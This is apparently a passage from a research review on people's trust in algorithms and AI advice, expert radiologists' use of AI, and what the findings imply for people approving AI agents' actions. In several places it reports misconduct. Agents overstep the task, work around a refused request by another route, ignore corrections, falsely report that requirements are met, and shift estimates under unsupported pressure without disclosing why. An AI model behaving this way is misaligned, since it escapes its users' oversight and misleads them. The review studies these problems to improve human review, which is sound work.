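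In Experiment 1D, 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision-making, looked at the materials for the dating experiment and predicted its results. On average they expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given the algorithm's advice more weight.

### Where the preference shrank

In Experiment 3, 403 people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, they chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The preference was weaker in the second group because people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, while confidence in the algorithm was about the same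 in both groups.

Experiment 4 compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security and made forecasts for their jobs more often. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and gave the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on these forecasts was 20%, 12% and 54%, respectively.

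Laypeople again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% that is usual in research on advice. They therefore resisted advice in general and did not share the laypeople's preference for algorithms, but the experiment does not show that they especially distrusted algorithms.

The professionals largely disregarded the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is 2(p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the laypeople did better when it came from an algorithm.

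This comparison uses only three forecasts, and the quality of the advice varied. Tesla fell just short of 80,000 cars, so the advice of 20% scored 0.08 (lower is better). Britain did begin leaving the EU, so the advice of 54% scored 0.42. The sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline, so the advice of 12% scored 1.55, and anyone whose first forecast was higher would have done worse by following it. With more questions like that one, the professionals' resistance to advice might have made them more accurate. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were seven years older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

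### After people see an algorithm err

Logg and colleagues never showed people how accurate the algorithm had been, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did so in *Algorithm Aversion*, across five studies with 2,367 people in total.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how well real students had done there. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both. A fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

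In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people. Yet people who had seen its forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This was also true when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgment does not fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. According to Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), this is partly because people assume that an algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes.

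In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to get people to use a model they knew to be imperfect. They asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as they wished.

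In one study, people were considerably more likely to choose a forecasting model if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better predictions as a result. In a second, people who could make only small changes were about as willing to use the model as those who could make larger ones. In a third, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model's forecasts were better than their own.

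This is a good result when the model is better than its user. It is less reassuring for agents, because letting users edit a command or delete a line from a plan could make them more willing to accept the rest without making them better at finding errors in it. In the overreach experiment, people reported a high sense of control whether or not they had blocked much.

### Reconciling the two findings

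Whether people chose before or after seeing the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues report that most people who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it, which agrees with algorithm appreciation. Aversion set in after people saw mistakes. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite the 2015 result as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although Dietvorst and colleagues had limited their claim to people who have seen an algorithm err.

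Another explanation, proposed by Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund in a 2024 working paper, is that people express aversion to algorithms when they imagine a situation but use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make real judgments (summarised in Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024, *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*). That could explain why surveys are less favourable to algorithms than experiments on advice. For example, Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, found that people were about evenly divided when choosing between an algorithm and a person they knew nothing about. A short description of the data behind the algorithm moved many of them towards choosing it.

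But the distinction between real and hypothetical decisions cannot explain the 2015 result, because those participants made real forecasts for money, so both explanations are probably needed.

Sunstein and Gaffe say two other differences between studies matter. People are more averse to an algorithm when the alternative is an expert, such as a doctor, than when it is a randomly chosen person, and in Logg's experiments the alternative was mostly other participants. People also trust algorithms less for tasks they consider subjective. Sunstein and Gaffe cite Castelo and colleagues, who found that people preferred an algorithm's advice on driving directions but a person's advice on romantic partners. In Logg's Experiment 1C, however, people gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting attraction, so their opinion of algorithms may not match how they use them.

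### Relying more and relying too much

Relying more on an algorithm than on a person is over-reliance only if following the algorithm makes people's answers worse.

In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people made a visual estimate. Some received the guess of one random earlier participant, and others received advice from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 participants. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the single guess (0.34 versus 0.24), but still far too little by the researchers' standard. The researchers put the ideal weight at about 0.5 for one person's guess and 1 for the average of 314, so people fell short by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

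Whether advice is worth following also depends on the person's first answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), people estimated the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. If a language model suggested 300, someone who first guessed 200 would get closer by adopting the suggestion, but someone who first guessed 380 would get further away.

Ignoring an algorithm can also be sensible, since a person may have information the algorithm lacks, as Sunstein and Gaffe point out. For example, the developer in the coding session might know that a colleague is still using a branch with an old-looking name.

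The experiments on algorithm appreciation cannot show that people follow algorithms too readily, because nearly all the advice in them was good. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to give people wrong advice and see whether they accept it.

### Wrong suggestions from language models

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 400 people answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars. They answered once alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. Some people saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of three versions meant to prevent over-reliance:

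- a warning to check the model's answer
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain of
- guidance towards an answer, without the answer itself

These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow the model less, so they also rejected more good advice. Only the warning helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. The guidance without an answer helped people trust themselves when they should, but it took significantly longer to read. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the model than after a right one.

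Reducing over-reliance can increase a person's total errors. As a simplified example, suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 questions, and the model is right on 80 of them and the person on 20. If she follows the model 90% of the time, regardless of whether it is right, she accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. If a warning makes her follow it only 60% of the time, she accepts 12 wrong answers and rejects 32 right ones. Her over-reliance has fallen by a third, but her total errors have risen from 26 to 44.

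If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the warning would still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the total damage from 188 units to 152. This case is more relevant to an agent's high-stakes actions, but the first calculation is probably closer for routine edits.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task that more closely resembles approval. They asked 2,784 people to judge whether suggested values for companies' carbon dioxide emissions were right. An AI system had supposedly taken the values from tables in company reports, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. They varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

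People who had to make corrections put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Approval prompts create a similar imbalance, because approving takes one keystroke, while refusing may require explaining what the agent should do instead. If the result carries over to these prompts, people would refuse more of the steps they should refuse when they could do so without giving an explanation.

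The bonus had no consistent effect, which gives little support to the idea that people miss errors simply because they have nothing at stake. However, a small bonus on an annotation task is a weaker incentive than the risk of losing one's own files.

The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptical people found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they had not simply rejected more of everything. People who favoured automation tended to accept wrong suggestions. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something that goes along with scepticism, such as careful reading, may be the real cause. If attitudes do matter, people who choose to use agents may be worse than average at reviewing their actions, because they probably think better of AI than other people do.

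*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave when they accept false information. In the study, 77 people, mostly students, used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items for survival in an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying.

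People who let few errors into their work read the task carefully at the start, checked the chatbot's answer and then worked more independently, often editing what they had pasted. People who let in many errors tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them doubted an answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the false information anyway, so doubting an answer is not enough if people check it only with the chatbot.

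Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set the time limits so that they would need its help to finish. The limits probably made people rely on it more. The patterns are also correlations, so making people read the task first would not necessarily make them catch more errors.

### From advice to approval prompts

None of these experiments tested approval prompts, so applying their results to agents is an inference. The most important difference is that people usually answer a prompt without first forming their own answer. For example, when an agent proposes to delete a dozen branches, the developer has not already listed the ones she would delete. She therefore has nothing to compare the proposal with, and researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice.

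Approval prompts probably make over-reliance more likely because they show the agent's proposal together with the request for a decision. Bo and colleagues had people answer alone first because showing advice alongside the question can produce artificially high over-reliance in people who have no stake in the task. Agent users, however, do have a stake in their own work. A developer could form her own answer first if she were asked to name the old branches before seeing the agent's list. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers record their own view first.

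The developer must also approve or reject a whole command, whereas someone guessing a weight can move part of the way towards the advice. An average weight on advice of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway, or that 45% of people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. These cases would lead to very different approval rates, so the average isn't enough to predict which one to expect.

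The experiments also don't show that people approve harmful steps because a machine proposed them. In the overreach experiment, people who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, but they might have done the same for a human assistant. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same requests and telling half the participants that the requests came from a colleague.

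Algorithm aversion, the tendency to become warier of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, may offer less protection when mistakes take longer to notice. Participants in the 2015 studies saw the true result straight after each forecast, whereas an agent's user may not discover a deleted branch for weeks. More experienced Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve more often, although people who had lost confidence in the agent may have stopped using it and dropped out of the comparison. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. If people become warier only after errors they can see, they will give the least scrutiny to an agent that rarely fails in obvious ways, even if some of its errors are hidden.

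## Whether experts review better and whether their corrections count

If laypeople follow machines too readily, one remedy is to have experts review instead. A common complaint is that this doesn't help, because people trust the machine and ignore the experts' feedback. The complaint combines three claims that need separate evidence: that experts disregard the machine's advice, that they catch its errors, and that other people or the machine ignore their feedback. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a professional's judgment with a reference diagnosis. There is much less evidence on the third.

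### Experts who underuse accurate advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The reference diagnosis was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, which is a sensible standard but can still be wrong.

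The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Those who saw its estimates moved towards them, narrowing the average gap between radiologist and AI by 18.3%. However, they became no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the reference diagnosis by 4%. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

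These radiologists gave the AI some weight, but too little. People in the experiment *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave AI advice too little weight. In Logg and colleagues' Experiment 4, national security professionals discounted advice from both people and an algorithm, so some of this resistance may have little to do with machines.

Doctors have made similarly poor use of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of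 GPT-4 found a modest benefit for physicians.

Resistance can also fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as closely. We can't tell which from the rejection rate, just as we can't tell from an approval rate whether a developer reads the prompts she approves.

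In the same records, radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. When doctors rescanned these patients within 30 days, the radiologists and the AI agreed in 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistaken, but the figure is not an error rate, because treatment can dissolve a clot within a month and doctors do not rescan every patient.

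### Experts misled by wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one to a standard category of cancer risk, with a supposed AI system suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

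| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. A radiologist who works with a real product for months may also learn where it tends to fail.

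*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with results more favorable to experts. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), sometimes falsely. Of 30 scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had too few readers to show that great experience makes people immune to false marks, but the results agree with the mammography study that experience helps.

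Wrong AI advice can lead professionals to make worse decisions than they would without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. However, this comparison might miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a serious mistake.

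### How the same expert can do both

Radiologists trusted an AI too little in one experiment and too much in another, but the mammography results show both errors. Even when the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists of every level gave a different answer about a fifth of the time. They also accepted a lot of wrong suggestions. They made both errors because they could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

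Agarwal and colleagues found a second reason in the way radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. They described this with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. In their best-fitting model, a radiologist's final odds of disease were roughly:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

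The AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate raises the odds of the disease above the odds implied by its usual rate. An exponent of 1 means full weight, so radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence far less.

They also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, and the AI's estimate is 25%. The AI's odds (1/3) are three times the odds before anyone reads the X-ray (1/9), so the strength of its evidence is 3. The formula gives 0.25^0.88 × 3^0.26 ≈ 0.39, a probability of about 28%, which is higher than either estimate.

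Whether the radiologist's 28% is too low or too high depends on what the AI detected. If it detected something separate from the shadow, the correct odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, and she raised her estimate too little. If it detected only the same shadow, it added no information, so she should have stayed at 20% and the AI made her estimate less accurate.

In the experiment, the AI's estimates improved radiologists' judgments when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and worsened them when it was uncertain. These effects cancelled out on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that software should usually send a case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

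An approval prompt can't follow this advice completely, because it has to show the reviewer what the agent wants to do, but it can leave out the agent's reasons. If an agent wants to delete a branch because its name suggests nobody needs it, a developer who reads the same name and agrees may feel that two judgments support the deletion, though both rest on the same evidence. She would learn more by checking the date of the last change or messaging the branch's owner.

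### What professionals add and what they overlook

Professionals are most useful when they know something the machine doesn't, as the clinical histories showed. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for the same effect among college advisers at Georgia State University. An algorithm flagged students at risk of doing badly, and advisers met them and decided how to help. One adviser learned that a student's medical condition made it hard to walk far, and helped arrange classes in nearby buildings. The university's administrative data would not have suggested this.

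The five advisers in the programme recorded 5,269 meetings. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether an adviser's choice of help was related to a student's later results after accounting for the data an algorithm could use. They found this relationship for five kinds of help, and estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. They also prove that such records alone cannot show whether an adviser chose well, since the same pattern could arise if advisers gave more help to students who were already in trouble. The two-thirds figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the advisers used good judgment.

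Professionals can also correct a machine's suggestions but overlook what it has left out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training to mark the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to one of more than 400,000 labels. Fourteen were medical students, so they had more expertise than the public but less than senior doctors.

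In the first part, the clinicians chose a term and the software suggested ten labels. They seldom searched beyond the suggestions when a correct label was among them (17% of the time), but usually did when the software had failed on a difficult term (82% to 85%). They had learned which terms the software handled poorly, but this did not protect them well when it failed on other terms. To test this, the researchers removed the correct label from some lists where the clinicians would have expected to find it. The clinicians searched less often on those terms (73%), and they marked and labelled only 53% of them correctly, compared with 76% for clinicians who had the full lists or no lists.

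In the second part, the software marked and labelled many terms in advance. The typical clinician accepted only 17% of its wrong labels, but clinicians with suggestions found fewer of the harder terms that the software had left unmarked (58%, compared with 74% for those without suggestions). In a survey afterwards, everyone who had received suggestions said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

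Clinicians' susceptibility to wrong labels varied widely and had little to do with their skill. One accepted 8% of the wrong labels, while another accepted 58% despite having done better than average in the first part. An organisation that picks reviewers only for their skill at the work could therefore choose some who often accept a machine's mistakes.

Similarly, a developer reviewing an agent's plan might correct two of its five steps without noticing that it lacks a sixth, such as backing up the branches before deleting them.

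### Whether people and organisations listen to experts

Experts' corrections matter only if somebody acts on them, and there is little sign that people generally prefer a machine's word to an expert's. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which people trusted a human expert more than an algorithm for 77% of the tasks listed. This is weak evidence against the complaint that laypeople trust machines and ignore experts, since people were rating their trust in imagined experts and did not have to choose between conflicting recommendations.

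Bo, Mok and Anderson asked whether language models share this preference, which matters when an agent has to weigh a person's judgment against another program's output. The eight models they tested in mid-2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. The researchers then showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true results, and asked it to bet on one of them. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, often even when it was the worse predictor.

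The effect did not last. When the researchers repeated the test in January 2026, newer models were much better at picking the stronger predictor and had only a slight remaining preference for algorithms. Their stated trust had also shifted towards algorithms. So there is no good reason to think that today's agents systematically discount human experts, though the rapid change is a reason for developers to test each new model.

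The evidence on how agents respond to corrections in practice is mostly anecdotal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing an agent's requests and then watching it take another route. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their attempts to correct an agent midway often failed. These reports show that agents sometimes disregard corrections, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether an expert's corrections work better than a beginner's.

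The evidence on organisations is no stronger. The college advisers wrote 1,888 comments explaining what they had learned from students and what they had done. The original evaluations of the programme did not analyse these comments, which were hard to use in a statistical evaluation. Schechtman and colleagues read them only years later. A company could likewise log its reviewers' reasons for refusals and never use them to change the agent's rules.

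### Agents that give way too easily

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by adopting a reviewer's opinion when the reviewer has given no evidence for it. Richard Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this by having language models play a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the manufacturer's management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

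After the model gave its estimate, it received a message saying that someone thought the figure was too high or too low. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The message said that no further information was available and asked the model to reconsider. For comparison, a neutral message asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

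Wang ran the experiment on 12 combinations of model and reasoning level. The table shows how often five of them changed their estimates, and each percentage is based on 36 trials.

| Model | Neutral request | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
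| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 8% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

The partner's unsupported opinion changed the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 combinations, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The changes could be large. When the partner called the figure too high, Sonnet lowered its estimate by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the team's, which would be about $220,000 in the case above.

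Most of the models resisted the CFO, who had an interest in the result. They seem to have sensibly distinguished people with a stake from people without one, but then treated a disinterested person's unsupported opinion as a reason to revise. In the first round, models that received documents supporting management's explanation generally moved their estimates towards management's figure, so they could also respond to real evidence.

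When the GPT-6 models and Opus gave way, it was almost always towards a larger and more cautious estimate. A reviewer who wrongly thought the figure too low could therefore push them into unnecessary work. The models changed their estimates without new evidence, but the experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show how often this made them wrong.

When a model changes its answer to match the reviewer's like this, human review provides less protection than it appears to. A company might think it has two judgments when the agent has only repeated the reviewer's. Models that revised their estimates usually justified the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of the explanations mentioned the person who had disagreed, so someone reading the file later could mistake the result for independent agreement.

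Wang suggests instructing agents to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, and logging every challenge and change. He has not tested the instruction. It would also need an exception for permissions. An agent should ask why an auditor disputes an estimate, because the estimate can be right or wrong. But if a developer refuses to let it delete a branch, it should obey without asking for evidence, because she is deciding what it may do.

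### Which expertise a prompt demands

The experts in these studies knew their subject, but a reviewer of an agent's actions may also need to know about security and about the agent itself. Subject expertise means knowing what a good result looks like in a field such as programming, accounting or medicine. Security expertise means knowing what a command can reach and how an attacker might misuse it. Familiarity with the agent means knowing which mistakes it tends to make and when its reports are unreliable.

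The evidence is strongest for subject expertise. It includes the studies of radiologists and *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), which reports that doctors from other specialties relied more on an AI's reading of a scan than radiologists did and were more vulnerable to its errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people without specialist knowledge of the questions, who knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right and could check them online. After doing so, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

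Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, so general subject knowledge should become less useful to a reviewer as models improve. Private knowledge, such as which branch a colleague is still using, should stay useful for longer.

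There is less evidence on security expertise. Technically skilled browser users were no more careful about warnings than other people, and developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without review more often than other developers. But neither group consisted of security specialists, and people who can program don't necessarily know how someone might attack a program.

Familiarity with an agent can both help and harm review. The clinicians learned which terms the software handled badly, but they were less alert when it failed somewhere unexpected. Experienced Claude Code users turn on auto-approve more often, so they may never apply what they know about the agent's mistakes to an individual step.

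Different prompts call for different knowledge, as these examples show.

| What the agent asks or reports | Knowledge the reviewer needs most | What she has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the login code checks passwords | Programming and security | Whether the code works, and whether it opens a way in |
| Run `cargo build` with an unfamiliar package | Security | What the package can do while it is being built |
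| Delete a dozen branches from the team's server | The team's current work | Whose branches they are and whether anyone needs them |
| Pay a new supplier | Accounting and fraud | Whether the invoice is genuine and the bank details belong to the supplier |
| "All requirements met" | Familiarity with the agent | Whether it carried out the steps it reports |

Deciding whether the user wanted the action takes no professional expertise, because only the user knows what she meant. Even a security specialist could not tell whether the developer wanted the team's branches deleted.

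Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who should answer a prompt. A company can send prompts about new packages to its security team and prompts about payments to its accountants. A developer working alone has nobody to pass them to, so she depends more on the information in the prompt.
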